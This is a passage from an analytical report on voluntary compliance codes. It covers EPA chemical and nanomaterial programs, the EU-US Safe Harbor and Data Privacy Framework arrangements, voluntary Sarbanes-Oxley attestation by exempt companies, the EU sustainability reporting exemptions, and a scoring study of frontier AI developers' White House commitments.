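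The EPA did not issue the final rule until March 2006. It covered 17 chemicals, one of which the agency soon dropped. By July 2007 the EPA had compelled testing of 16 chemicals, or 6% of the remaining orphans, and it hoped to propose a second rule in 2008 for about 40 more. The delay was largely due to the law that had made a voluntary program attractive. For each chemical the EPA had to show exposure, inadequate data and a need for tests, and it had to prepare an economic analysis and get approval from the White House budget office.

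The EPA could more easily obtain information that companies already held, because it did not first have to prove that new tests were necessary. In August 2006 it ordered the makers of 243 orphan chemicals to report production and exposure data and submit unpublished safety studies.

Most sponsors committed before anyone could know how slowly the EPA would act. The threat of EPA action seems to have persuaded companies to join while it was still believable, but it gave them little reason to finish on time afterward. A company that missed its deadline risked only bad publicity, mostly from the EDF, which built its own tracking database after the industry abandoned the one it had promised.

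### Nanomaterials outside the review of new chemicals

A substance can behave differently at the scale of nanometres, and some very small particles may cross barriers in the body that stop larger ones. But the EPA decides whether a chemical is new by its molecular identity, not by the size of its particles. Titanium dioxide is on the agency's inventory of existing chemicals, so a company that starts making it in 10-nanometre particles does not have to notify the agency. Carbon nanotubes do need a notice, because the EPA treats them as a different substance from graphite.

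The EPA designed the Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program to learn about the materials this rule left out, although makers of new chemicals could join too. In the basic part, the EPA asked companies for information they already had about a material's properties, uses, hazards and safety precautions. The form was a modified version of the one companies file for new chemicals, and the EPA reviewed the answers in a similar way, so this part was almost a pure opt-in code. In a second, "in-depth" part, companies would pay for new tests.

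Before the launch, the EPA's *Supporting Statement for an Information Collection Request (ICR)* estimated that about 600 firms made or used nanoscale materials. It forecast that 180 would join over three years and submit 240 reports, and that 5 to 25 would take part in testing. To recruit them, the EPA contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations directly.

The results fell far short. By 8 December 2008, according to the EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009), 29 companies or associations had submitted information on 123 materials, and seven more companies had promised to do so. The 29 were about 5% of the estimated 600 firms, though that estimate came from a worldwide survey and the number of American firms was smaller. Only four companies had agreed to take part in testing, and they offered carbon nanotubes and a carbon nanoparticle. Nanotubes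 already needed EPA review, so the testing part drew mainly firms that the law covered anyway.

The EPA also estimated, by comparing the submissions with a supplier database and an inventory of consumer products, that companies had not reported about 90% of the nanoscale materials likely to be on the market. The estimate is rough because those sources missed some materials that were on sale and included foreign suppliers and some products that the law does not cover, such as cosmetics. Counting materials may also understate the program's coverage, since companies had reported 12 of the 14 nanomaterials that governments had chosen for international testing. Nobody measured coverage by the amount produced or by how many people were exposed.

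Very few submissions included studies of toxicity or of what happens to the material in the environment, the information the EPA most needed. Many companies also claimed that some of their information was confidential, so the EPA could publish only limited details. It did not say how much information these claims covered. An EPA official later estimated that up to 90% of the compulsory notices for new chemicals also contained confidentiality claims.

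Despite these gaps, the EPA called the program a success at its midpoint because it had learned a lot in less than a year. But it also concluded that most companies were not inclined to test their materials voluntarily. Britain's environment department began a similar scheme in September 2006 and had received 11 submissions after about two years, nine from industry and two from academics.

### The slow move to a binding rule

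The EPA ended its program in December 2009 and began to write binding rules. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Needs to Manage Nanomaterial Risks More Effectively* (2011) attributed the change to "minimal industry participation" and found that the agency still lacked the data to manage the risks. The inspector general also criticised the EPA because its offices had no formal process for sharing any information the new rules might bring in. The draft rules were then awaiting approval from the budget office.

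The EPA's reporting rule, issued in January 2017, requires a one-time report on each material's identity, production, uses and exposure, along with any safety information the company has. According to *EPA Issues Final Guidance on Nanotechnology Reporting Rule*, a note by the law firm Wiley, firms that had handled such materials in the previous three years had until August 2018 to file. The deadline came more than ten years after the voluntary program began.

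The program accounts for only two of those years, though critics of voluntary codes would see this as a case of a code delaying regulation. EDF (2017) attributes the slow progress to opposition from industry and other parts of the federal government. It also notes that the EPA rejected industry's argument that the agency's power to collect such information was tightly limited. If the EPA was right, it could have required these reports instead of asking for them in 2008.

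The EPA's *Control of Nanoscale Materials under the Toxic Substances Control Act* notes that small manufacturers and processors are exempt from this kind of reporting, so even the binding rule does not reach every firm. Before the voluntary program, the EPA cited an estimate that 80% of nanotechnology manufacturers had fewer than 20 staff, so the exemption may leave out many of the firms the program failed to recruit.

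### Why one program filled up and the other did not

The difference in uptake fits the idea that a regulatory threat brings firms in, but the two programs differed in too many other ways to prove it. The comparison within the Challenge's own industry is better evidence. Cost is unlikely to explain the difference. The EPA estimated that a nanomaterial report would take 153 hours and cost $7,968, while a Challenge sponsor had to prepare a full set of data and possibly pay for animal tests. However, $7,968 is a lot for a firm with ten employees and no experience of chemical regulation, and the EPA warned that its estimate might not fit such firms.

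The structure of the two industries probably mattered more. Large, established companies made most of the high-volume chemicals. They belonged to associations that could organise consortia, and they had a shared reputation to repair. The nanomaterials industry was new and spread across electronics, health care, energy and other fields. Its firms may also have feared stigma, because a start-up selling a new kind of particle could frighten its customers by admitting that the product needed testing. A maker of bulk solvents lost little by the same admission, since the public already distrusted chemicals. The EPA did not test this explanation in its reports.

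Reporting could also create legal trouble for firms. The EPA says the nanomaterials program helped it identify several companies that should have filed notices for their nanotubes or fullerenes, which are cage-shaped carbon molecules. This risk gave firms that were unsure of their legal position a good reason not to take part.

The EPA also had a complete list of the chemicals eligible for the Challenge, because companies already had to report large production volumes to it. The EDF could therefore name many of the companies that left a chemical without a sponsor. No comprehensive register of nanomaterials existed, so the EPA had to estimate the market from other people's databases. It would have had difficulty threatening the firms that stayed out of the nanomaterials program, because it did not know who most of them were.

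In both programs, companies were much more willing to share information they already had than to pay for new tests. The nanomaterials program received 123 reports but only four offers to test, and sponsors in the Challenge avoided new tests wherever they could. Companies remained reluctant even under the threat of a rule, and the 2017 rule itself requires only safety information that they already have.

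## American firms that pledged to follow European privacy rules

Makers of nanomaterials gained little by reporting to the EPA, but American companies that wanted personal data from Europe (information about identifiable people, such as customers or employees) had a stronger reason to accept a rule that did not bind them. Since 1995, EU law has generally barred companies from sending such data to countries whose data protection the European Commission has not judged adequate. The United States had no general privacy law, so the country did not qualify. From 2000, however, an individual American company could qualify by promising to follow the main European principles.

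The first arrangement, Safe Harbor, lasted from 2000 to 2015. Privacy Shield ran from 2016 to 2020, and the Data Privacy Framework has been in force since 2023. All three are opt-in codes, but the American firms that join agree to follow a condensed version of the European rules. The law bound the European company that sent the data, and that company needed its American partner to qualify. In this respect the arrangements resemble the supply chains that spread ISO 14001.

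### How the promise became enforceable

Suppose that in 2005 a payroll company in Ohio wanted to process a German manufacturer's staff records. It first had to commit to seven principles in its privacy policy: tell people what data it collected and why, let them refuse some uses, pass data on only to recipients that protected it, keep the data secure, keep it accurate, let people see their own records, and provide a way to enforce these principles. The policy had to state publicly that the company followed the principles and name an independent body to hear complaints, which for staff records was a panel of European data protection authorities.

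The company then declared to the US Department of Commerce that it complied. The department checked that the declaration was complete and added the company to a public list, where the German manufacturer could look it up. The company had to renew its declaration every year. This was self-certification, since no outsider had to inspect how the company handled data.

The promise got its legal force from Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, an American consumer law that prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. No American statute required the Ohio company to follow the European principles, but once it had said publicly that it did, ignoring them became a deception that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could punish. A company that left the scheme still had to apply the principles to data it had received as a member, for as long as it held the data.

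Banks and telecommunications companies could not join the Safe Harbour scheme because the FTC had no power over them. European telecoms operators complained that many of their American competitors could join, according to the European Commission's 2013 review, *On the Functioning of the Safe Harbour*.

### Who joined and why

Membership grew from 400 companies in 2004 to 3,246 in September 2013. About 60% of members had 250 employees or fewer, whereas large companies had dominated 33/50 and Responsible Care.

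Small companies joined because they needed access to the European market. Quartz's *Hundreds of American companies are lying about data privacy* explains that many American firms could not have done business smoothly in Europe without Safe Harbor. Alternatives, such as contracts with approved privacy terms, were often less practical. The European Commission gave the example of MasterCard, which deals with thousands of banks and could not have replaced its membership with contracts. Safe Harbor therefore offered exempt firms something they wanted, which the gentler inspections of 33/50 could not do.

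Nobody counted how many American companies received personal data from Europe, so the share that pledged to follow European privacy rules is unknown. The pledges probably covered a much larger share of the data, since the firms that made them included internet companies with hundreds of millions of European users.

This reward came with the listing, so until somebody noticed, a listed company that ignored the principles could receive the same data as one that followed them. European companies complained that this put them at a disadvantage. In 2010 the German data protection authorities told exporters to check for themselves that an American recipient's certification was still valid.

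### What checks of members found

The European Commission reviewed Safe Harbor in 2002 and found that a substantial number of members were not open enough about their commitments. Its 2004 review examined a tenth of the members in detail and found that fewer than half of those had posted privacy policies that reflected all seven Safe Harbor principles.

In *The US Safe Harbor* (2008), Chris Connolly, a director of the Australian consultancy Galexia, tested every company on the Safe Harbor list as of October 2008. Connolly compared their privacy policies with the enforcement principle, which requires an affordable, independent way to settle complaints. Fewer companies remained after each check.

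| Check | Companies left |
|---|---|
| Entries on the list | 1,597 |
| Current members, without duplicates | 1,109 |
| Privacy policy can be reached and mentions Safe Harbor | 925 |
| Policy explains how to settle disputes | 646 |
| Dispute service is affordable | 539 |
| Remaining checks, such as a policy open to the public | 348 |

Only 31% of current members passed. Companies that sent complainants to commercial arbitrators failed the affordability check. One of these services charged between $120 and $1,200 an hour, with a four-hour minimum and a $950 administration fee, which is far too much for someone who wants a marketing firm to delete an old address.

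The result may be too harsh on some companies. The last checks removed 151 that showed their privacy policy only on request or behind a password, and some of these may have joined only to handle their own employees' records. But counting all 151 as passes would raise the share that passed to only 45%. The test was also lenient because Connolly did not check the other six principles.

The missing policies also made the most negligent members the hardest to prosecute. The FTC can punish a company for breaking a public promise, but a company that publishes no privacy policy has made no promise to break. Connolly quotes the European Commission's 2004 review, which concluded that without a public commitment the FTC would have no authority to enforce the principles.

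Things had improved somewhat by 2013. The Department of Commerce told 56% of first-time applicants that year to correct their policies or applications, up from 18% in 2010, and the share that were never listed rose from 6% to 12%. The corrections are direct evidence that the scheme changed at least what companies wrote. Yet more than 30% of members still gave no information on their websites about settling disputes. By the end of 2011 the department had removed 323 companies from the list, but apparently none because it had found them breaking the principles. Most had closed, merged or asked to leave.

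All of these checks compared documents with other documents. The European Commission noted that nobody fully evaluated what members did with the data, and there is no public register of how companies handle personal information like the Toxics Release Inventory for pollution. How much joining changed members' practices is therefore unknown. Some would have protected the data anyway, under a contract or because they applied European rules everywhere, while others may have changed only their websites.

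Safe Harbor's defenders relied mostly on what companies told them. The Future of Privacy Forum (2013), a think tank, interviewed company executives, who said that the threat of FTC enforcement and of damage to their reputation did a lot to ensure compliance. That is plausible, but executives of member companies had an interest in saying so.

### False claims and the FTC

Connolly found 206 companies that claimed Safe Harbor membership on their websites but were not current members. More than half of these claims were over a year out of date. Many of the companies had failed to renew, perhaps through carelessness, but any customer who relied on the claim was still misled. Private certification did not solve the problem, since 36 of the 206 also had accreditation as Safe Harbor members from a commercial privacy-seal program.

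Galexia repeated the count in 2013 and found 427 false claims. Membership had nearly tripled by then, so false claims per 100 current members had fallen from about 19 to 13. Galexia (2013) told the European Parliament that compliance and enforcement had improved somewhat but that false claims and non-compliance remained high.

The FTC was slow to enforce Safe Harbor. It had promised to give priority to complaints referred by European authorities, but received none in the scheme's first ten years. It then began to look for Safe Harbor violations in every privacy investigation, and completed ten cases between 2009 and 2012. Most were against companies that kept claiming to be certified after letting their certification lapse. According to Foley's *FTC Obtains Consent Orders Against Companies Claiming to Be Safe Harbor Certified*, the first six such companies could have avoided the cases by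 renewing their certification or editing their policies.

The cases against Google, Facebook and Myspace had larger consequences, because the companies accepted orders that required comprehensive privacy programs and independent assessments for 20 years. In 2012 Google also agreed to pay $22.5 million to settle allegations that it had violated an FTC order, not for the original broken promise. Usually, a company caught once accepts an order and can face a large fine if it breaks that order.

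The risk of enforcement was slight for a small company. Kelley Drye's *FTC Targets Multiple Industries in International Safe Harbor Enforcement Actions* (2014) reports settlements with twelve more companies, including internet service providers and National Football League teams, over false Safe Harbor claims. Twelve is about 3% of the 427 such companies Galexia had counted a few months earlier.

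Under Privacy Shield, the FTC likewise settled with five companies, for example, over false claims of certification. One of them traded as Trueface.ai (*In the Matter of 214 Technologies, Inc*). According to PubKGroup, four had applied but never finished the process, and the fifth had let its certification lapse and ignored warnings from the Department of Commerce. The settlements barred all five from misrepresenting their participation in such programs again.

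The FTC's power therefore worked best against false claims of membership, which anyone could disprove in minutes by checking the list. Proving that a listed company used data for a purpose it had not disclosed takes information from inside the company, and the people affected rarely know that an American firm holds their data. By 2013 the private bodies that handled members' disputes had never referred a company to the FTC for ignoring a decision.

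### Two annulments over government surveillance

Safe Harbor ended because of American government surveillance, not because companies broke their promises. In 2013 leaked documents revealed the scale of that surveillance, including a program called PRISM, through which intelligence agencies obtained data from large internet companies. All of the companies involved appeared to be Safe Harbor members. The scheme had always let members depart from its principles for national security, but only "to the extent necessary". The European Commission questioned whether access on this scale was necessary, and pointed out that neither Europeans nor Americans could go to court to see, correct or erase the data the agencies had collected about them.

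The Austrian campaigner Max Schrems challenged Facebook's data transfers to the United States in Ireland. The Irish data protection authority declined to investigate, and the case reached the EU Court of Justice, which annulled the Safe Harbor decision in 2015. The court annulled Privacy Shield in 2020, in a second case involving Schrems. According to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025), the court's main reason in both rulings was that American surveillance did not meet European standards for privacy and legal redress.

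The Ohio payroll company could have followed all seven principles and still lost its legal basis for receiving data, because it could not promise that its own government would not access the records. The annulments are therefore weak evidence of whether members kept their word. They show that a voluntary code cannot replace a law when part of the harm comes from someone who has not signed the code. They also weakened the incentive to comply, since all members lost the scheme's benefits on the same day, whether or not they had complied.

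### The Data Privacy Framework

The European Commission approved the third arrangement in July 2023. The Department of Commerce now reviews a company's draft privacy policy and confirms with the chosen dispute service that the company has registered. The company may publish the policy and appear on the list only after these checks. The department sends reminders before the yearly deadline, removes companies that miss it, and publishes a separate list of former members with the reason each one left. These steps address many of the faults that Connolly found.

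According to the European Commission's *First periodic review of the functioning of the adequacy decision* (2024), more than 2,800 companies, 70% of them small or medium-sized, had joined the Data Privacy Framework by July 2024, compared with 2,400 in the equivalent period of Privacy Shield. By November 2026 there were more than 3,700, according to Duball's *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (2026). Companies have evidently kept joining despite the prospect of a third annulment.

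It is less clear whether anyone checks these firms' conduct. In the first year the Department of Commerce relied mainly on occasional searches of websites and social media to monitor them, found no violations and referred no company to the FTC. By October 2024 the FTC had issued no decisions under the framework, although it was investigating several members. Few people had complained. BBB National Programs, a dispute service, received 87 complaints from Europeans, two of them eligible, and VeraSafe, another dispute service, received 26, six of them eligible.

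Trade associations and companies told the European Commission that members had trained staff, reviewed contracts and assessed privacy risks. These would be changes in conduct if they happened, but the evidence again comes from the companies and their associations. The lack of complaints could mean that members behave well or that Europeans do not know whom to complain to. In 2013, the Commission warned that a lack of complaints to one of Safe Harbor's complaint bodies proved little.

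#### The framework in court

The new arrangement is also meant to address the surveillance rulings. Europeans can take complaints about American intelligence agencies to a Data Protection Review Court, which President Biden created within the Justice Department by executive order. Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the framework, arguing that the review court was not independent and that the agencies could still collect data in bulk without prior authorisation.

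The General Court dismissed the case on 3 September 2025. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *EU General Court Upholds EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*, it held that bulk collection does not need prior authorisation if a court can review it afterwards, and that the new body provides such a review. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice, which had annulled both earlier arrangements, and the appeal was still pending in November 2026. Iain Nash (2025), in *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe*, called the framework politically fragile and vulnerable to changes in Washington.

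One such change came on 29 June 2026, when the US Supreme Court upheld President Trump's decision to remove FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter without cause. Schrems's campaign group, noyb, argued the same day in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) that the framework had collapsed. EU treaties require an independent authority to oversee data protection, and by the group's count the European Commission's decision relies on the FTC 259 times. In July, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, asked the Commission to review the framework.

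Officials on both sides disagree with the critics. Alex Greenstein, who directs the framework at the Department of Commerce, said that the FTC could still enforce companies' public commitments and had a duty to do so. Louisa Klingvall, of the European Commission, said that the matter was under "ongoing assessment". She pointed out that the ruling mainly concerns the commercial side of the framework, not government access to data. That limits the damage in one respect, but it also makes this dispute different from the ones that ended Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, because the weak point, if the critics are right, is now the regulator that holds companies to their promises.

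The FTC still enforces such promises, though more gently. Three months before the ruling, it alleged that the dating app OkCupid had shared users' personal information with an unrelated AI company, contrary to its privacy policy. Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) describes this as the agency's first privacy case under Section 5 since Andrew Ferguson became its chair. Unlike many earlier settlements, the proposed order does not require a continuing compliance program. The FTC based its claim of deception on OkCupid's own policy and did not need a European framework. The same reasoning would apply to a company that publicly claimed to follow a voluntary code on AI and did not, if the claim was specific enough to be proved false.

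## Small companies exempt from audit and sustainability reporting rules

American firms that promised to follow European privacy rules could join a program and were listed by a government department. Firms below a size threshold may choose to meet the larger firms' requirements, but they usually have no such program or list, and nobody certifies their compliance. Because they opt in without a code, their behaviour shows how much voluntary compliance to expect when nobody organises it. Legislators create a similar choice whenever they limit a rule's scope, as the AI Act does with its risk classes.

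### The auditor's opinion on internal controls

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404(a) requires the managers of a public company to assess each year whether its internal controls over financial reporting work. These controls are routines that keep errors and fraud out of the accounts, such as barring the employee who approves an invoice from also paying it. Section 404(b) requires the company's outside auditor to test the controls and publish an opinion on them, called an attestation.

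The attestation duty has applied since 2004 to companies with a public float (the market value of shares held by outsiders) of at least $75 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) repeatedly postponed the duty for smaller companies. In July 2010 Congress exempted them permanently, which released about 5,500 companies, or 61% of all public companies. In 2012 Congress exempted most newly listed companies for up to five years. The SEC's *Accelerated Filer and Large Accelerated Filer Definitions* (2020) extended the exemption to companies with revenue below $100 million and a float below $700 million.

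Exempt companies must still have their accounts audited, and their managers must still assess internal controls. The companies may also choose to pay an auditor to attest to those controls. *Internal Controls* (2013), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office, counted how many did. It also counted restatements, which are corrections to published accounts.

| Year | Exempt companies | Bought an attestation | Restated: buyers | Restated: other exempt companies |
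|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 6,333 | 80 (1.3%) | 8.8% | 10.3% |
| 2006 | 5,858 | 103 (1.8%) | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| 2007 | 5,530 | 160 (2.9%) | 7.5% | 9.6% |
| 2008 | 5,915 | 256 (4.3%) | 6.6% | 7.4% |
| 2009 | 6,285 | 435 (6.9%) | 5.5% | 6.6% |
| 2010 | 6,166 | 350 (5.7%) | 4.6% | 7.8% |
| 2011 | 5,459 | 299 (5.5%) | 7.7% | 7.6% |

Even the peak of 6.9% probably overstates voluntary demand. In 2009 small companies expected the requirement to apply to them the following year, and GAO thinks some bought the attestation early for that reason. After Congress removed the prospect of a binding rule, the number of buyers fell by almost a third in two years. The share has hardly changed since. The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), a proposal to widen the exemption again, estimates that fewer than 6% of exempt companies complied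 voluntarily in 2024.

Some of the remaining buyers may have been required to obtain an attestation. The SEC notes that federal deposit insurance rules require banks to obtain one even if the securities rules exempt them. If the estimate counts such banks as volunteers, the true voluntary share is even lower.

### Why so few companies buy it

Companies with a market value below $10 billion that obtained an attestation in 2012 paid their auditors about $350,000 for it on average, or 29% of their audit bill. Small companies have less revenue over which to spread such costs. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) examined 98 companies that had lost their exemption and found that the median audit fee rose by $219,000, or 13%, in the first year the requirement applied to them. Fees had risen by a median of $80,000 the year before, and several people told the GAO that companies sometimes pay for a trial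 assessment before they lose the exemption. The sample excluded companies that had already published a voluntary attestation, so investors could not see this preparation.

Companies reported mostly internal benefits from attestation. In the GAO survey of 2012–13, 80% of companies that had an attestation thought it improved their controls, and 46% thought it helped them prevent or detect fraud. For each external benefit, such as easier access to capital, the share was at most 30%, except that more companies had gained confidence in the accounts of other companies with an attestation. This invites free riding, because much of the gain in trust goes to the rest of the market. The percentages are rough, because the survey had a response rate of only 25% and covered companies bound by the rule as well as volunteers.

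It is uncertain whether lenders and investors reward companies for voluntary attestation. Two credit rating agency representatives told the GAO that a voluntary attestation would increase their confidence in a company's reporting, while a third said it might make no difference to the rating. Some studies found that investors wanted a larger discount on the shares of newly listed companies that used the lighter rules. But those companies also disclosed less about executive pay and published fewer years of audited accounts, so the discount cannot be attributed to the missing attestation alone.

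Until 2020 investors also had no easy way to see which exempt companies had voluntarily bought an attestation. In 2013 the GAO recommended that the SEC consider making companies state whether they had one, and the SEC replied that investors could work it out from the filings. The SEC added a check box for this to the cover of the annual report in 2020. Four years later fewer than 6% of exempt companies were buying the attestation, so the check box does not seem to have persuaded many more to do so. The comparison is imperfect because the SEC also widened the exemption in 2020, which changed the group of exempt companies.

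### Better companies or better controls

The volunteers restated their accounts less often than other exempt companies, at an average yearly rate of 7.5% against 8.9%, according to the GAO. If the volunteers had restated at the other companies' rate each year, about 135 of them would have done so over the seven years, instead of 111. That difference is modest, and the gap between the two rates had disappeared by 2011.

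Self-selection could account for all of it. The GAO cites a working paper that found exempt companies were more likely to show signs of superior controls if they had volunteered. In 2011, volunteers' audit fees averaged 1.2% of revenue, against 3.4% for other exempt companies, even though the volunteers were buying more from their auditors. The academics the GAO asked could not fully explain this gap, but it would also arise if the volunteers had larger revenues.

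A company with poor controls has an obvious reason to avoid voluntary attestation, because it would be paying for a published opinion that its controls do not work. Many exempt companies are in this position. By the SEC's figures, managers at about 42% of companies in the smallest filing category report ineffective controls in a typical year, compared with 5% in the largest. About a quarter of the smallest companies reported ineffective controls in each of the four years up to 2024, so disclosing the weakness did not lead them to fix it. Voluntary attestation therefore attracts companies with good controls and misses those with the most to improve. King and Lenox feared the opposite in industry codes, where adverse selection would lead poor performers to join in order to hide.

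Restatements are also an awkward measure of quality. An auditor who tests a company's controls for the first time may find old errors, which the company then has to correct. The GAO counted restatements in the year they were announced, regardless of which years' accounts they corrected, so a first attestation could make a company look worse just as its accounts were improving. Conversely, a company that nobody examines closely may never discover its errors.

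### What happens at the threshold

Comparing companies just above and just below a size threshold is better than comparing volunteers with non-volunteers, because the companies should be similar except that the law binds only one group. When the regulator raises the threshold, researchers can also use difference-in-differences to compare the companies it releases with similar ones that remain bound. Economists call this a natural experiment because the law, rather than the companies, determines which group each company is in.

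In 2020 the SEC exempted companies below a new revenue limit from having an auditor attest to their internal controls. McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers*, compared these companies with those just above the limit, before and after the change. They found no evidence that the exempted companies later reported more material weaknesses (serious flaws in controls) or more misstatements. Most of the companies seem to have welcomed the exemption. The SEC, summarising research on the change, reports that attestation rates dropped significantly among the exempted companies, although they had already paid the start-up costs.

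If attestation makes little difference to such companies, the volunteers' lower restatement rate mostly reflects which companies volunteered. But the unchanged rate of reported weaknesses could hide some that nobody found, because only managers assessed the released companies' controls after the change. An earlier study by SEC staff had found that auditors' tests generally brought out flaws that managers had not disclosed. Companies with little revenue also tend to have simple accounts, so the finding of no harm may not hold for larger ones.

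Simple comparisons of the groups can be very misleading after a threshold moves. Audit Analytics' *Major Improvements Seen in ICFR Due to Filer Status Change* counts 337 companies that changed filing category between 2019 and 2020. The share of companies with ineffective controls fell from 12.8% to 9.1% in the middle category, which companies were leaving. Part of that drop came from weaker companies moving to another category, which lowers the share even if no company changes its controls.

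Companies can also distort comparisons between firms on either side of a threshold by deliberately staying below it. The SEC cites research covering 1992 to 2018 that found unusual numbers of companies just below three float thresholds, mainly because they had borrowed money instead of issuing shares. Another study found such bunching below $75 million from 2003 to 2009 but almost none from 2010 to 2015. Where bunching occurs, some of the companies just below the threshold have worked to stay there, and these are the least likely to follow the rule voluntarily. Bunching is also evidence that they wanted to avoid the rule enough to give up a cheaper or more convenient way of raising money.

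### A proposal to exempt most public companies

In May 2026 the SEC proposed to limit the attestation requirement to companies that have a float of at least $2 billion and have been public for five years. This would exempt 1,596 more companies, about 60% of those now covered. The proposal was still pending at the end of October 2026. Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, objects that about 81% of domestic companies would by default go without an attestation, and that Congress meant the exemption for new companies to be temporary.

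The SEC answers that the exempt companies would account for only about 6.5% of the market's total float. It also expects some to continue attestation voluntarily, since they are larger than the companies now exempt and already have the necessary systems. But if they behaved like today's exempt companies, fewer than 100 of the 1,596 would continue. The fall in attestation after 2020 suggests that past investment in controls will not lead many of them to continue.

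### The EU's sustainability reports

The European Union has recently released a far larger group of companies from a reporting duty. Its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022 would have required roughly 50,000 companies to publish externally checked reports on matters such as emissions, water use and working conditions. In 2025 the EU postponed the duty for companies that had not yet started reporting. In February 2026 it limited the directive to companies with both more than 1,000 employees and a net turnover above €450 million. The European Commission had estimated that its first proposal, which had a lower financial limit, would release about 80% of the companies.

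The released companies can instead use a voluntary standard for small and medium-sized firms, which the Commission recommended in July 2025. EFRAG, the body that advises the Commission on reporting rules, wrote it. Its basic part covers figures such as energy use, greenhouse gas emissions and workplace accidents, and a company does not need an auditor to use it. The voluntary standard is much lighter than the binding one, whereas an American company that volunteers buys the same attestation as a large one.

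Demand for the voluntary standard is most likely to come from banks and large customers. A parts maker with 300 employees may receive a different questionnaire from each manufacturer it supplies and another from its bank. A single standard report could answer most of their questions, much as a common code spared American chemical distributors a separate audit by every manufacturer. The 2026 law encourages this. When a larger company requests information for its own sustainability report, a company with up to 1,000 employees may refuse to provide more than the voluntary standard covers. But the law also weakens demand, because it exempts from reporting many of the customers that would have needed their suppliers' figures.

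It is too early to count reliably how many of the released companies still report. The new thresholds apply to financial years from 2027, so the first reports under them will appear in 2028, and many of the released companies had never published a report under the directive. Surveys of companies' intentions are a poor substitute, since a company loses nothing by saying it will continue. A later comparison of companies just above and just below 1,000 employees would be more convincing, but the data will be harder to collect than in the United States, where exempt companies still file accounts and tick a box. An unlisted European company that stops reporting may leave no public record of its emissions.

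The American figures suggest that uptake will be low where general investor confidence is the only reward. It could be much higher among suppliers whose main customer or bank asks for the report, because buyers who insisted on a certificate did much to spread ISO 14001. In that case, most of the companies that report will be those whose customer or bank asks them to, and they won't necessarily be the biggest polluters.

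## Frontier AI commitments made to governments

When the White House asked AI developers for safety promises in July 2023, no American law set safety requirements for the most capable AI models. The promises they made then, and again at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, are therefore gap-filling codes. A small public company can choose to buy the same auditor's opinion on its controls that the law requires of larger companies, but AI developers had no such standard to copy. Because no company was legally required to comply, researchers also had no regulated group to compare with the signatories.

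### What the companies promised

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. The White House fact sheet for the second round, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), sets out eight commitments. The companies agreed to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to share information about risks with governments and each other. They agreed to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model. They also agreed to make it easier for outsiders to report flaws, develop ways to mark AI-generated content, publish what their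 systems can and cannot do, study risks to society such as discrimination, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The White House called the commitments a "bridge to government action", and the companies said they would keep them until regulations on the same matters took effect. President Biden signed an executive order on AI that October. His successor revoked it in January 2025, but the voluntary commitments stayed in place.

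The July version covered only models more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company that trailed the leaders could therefore keep releasing models that the commitments did not cover. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own best. Coverage was probably high at the start, because the makers of all the models named in the July version had signed it.

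The Seoul commitments were fewer and more detailed. Sixteen companies signed on 21 May 2024, including G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Zhipu from China, Mistral from France, and Naver and Samsung from South Korea. Four more joined later. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the full text, each company promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework had to set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how the company would stay below them. A company that could not do so would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Companies could change their approach later but had to explain why publicly.

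No government set up a body to monitor either set of promises, and neither set included a penalty for breaking them. Under the Seoul text, each company was to report on its own progress and could withhold sensitive commercial information.

### How 16 companies scored on the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company rewards people who report flaws in its AI systems. They searched for evidence in what each of the 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024 and gave the company a point for each indicator the evidence showed it had met. They did not count press reports or leaks.

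The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13%.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information | 53% |
| Testing before release | 35% |
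| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reports of flaws by outsiders | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

The study's summary reports an average score of 17% on model weights, with 11 companies at zero. Its detailed tables, however, give Palantir full marks, which raises the average to 23% and leaves 10 companies at zero. Either average is the lowest among the eight commitments.

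The 92% for marking content is too high. Half of the companies did not make models that produce sound or images, but Wang and colleagues gave them full credit for a promise that did not apply to them. Leaving out those points lowers the overall average from 53% to about 50%. Another indicator, on joining a forum for sharing information, did not distinguish between the companies, because all 16 belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute.

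#### Why silence counted as failure

A company got no point for a promise it kept without saying so publicly. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven promises and scored zero on all of them. The study therefore measures demonstrated compliance, which may be lower than actual compliance.

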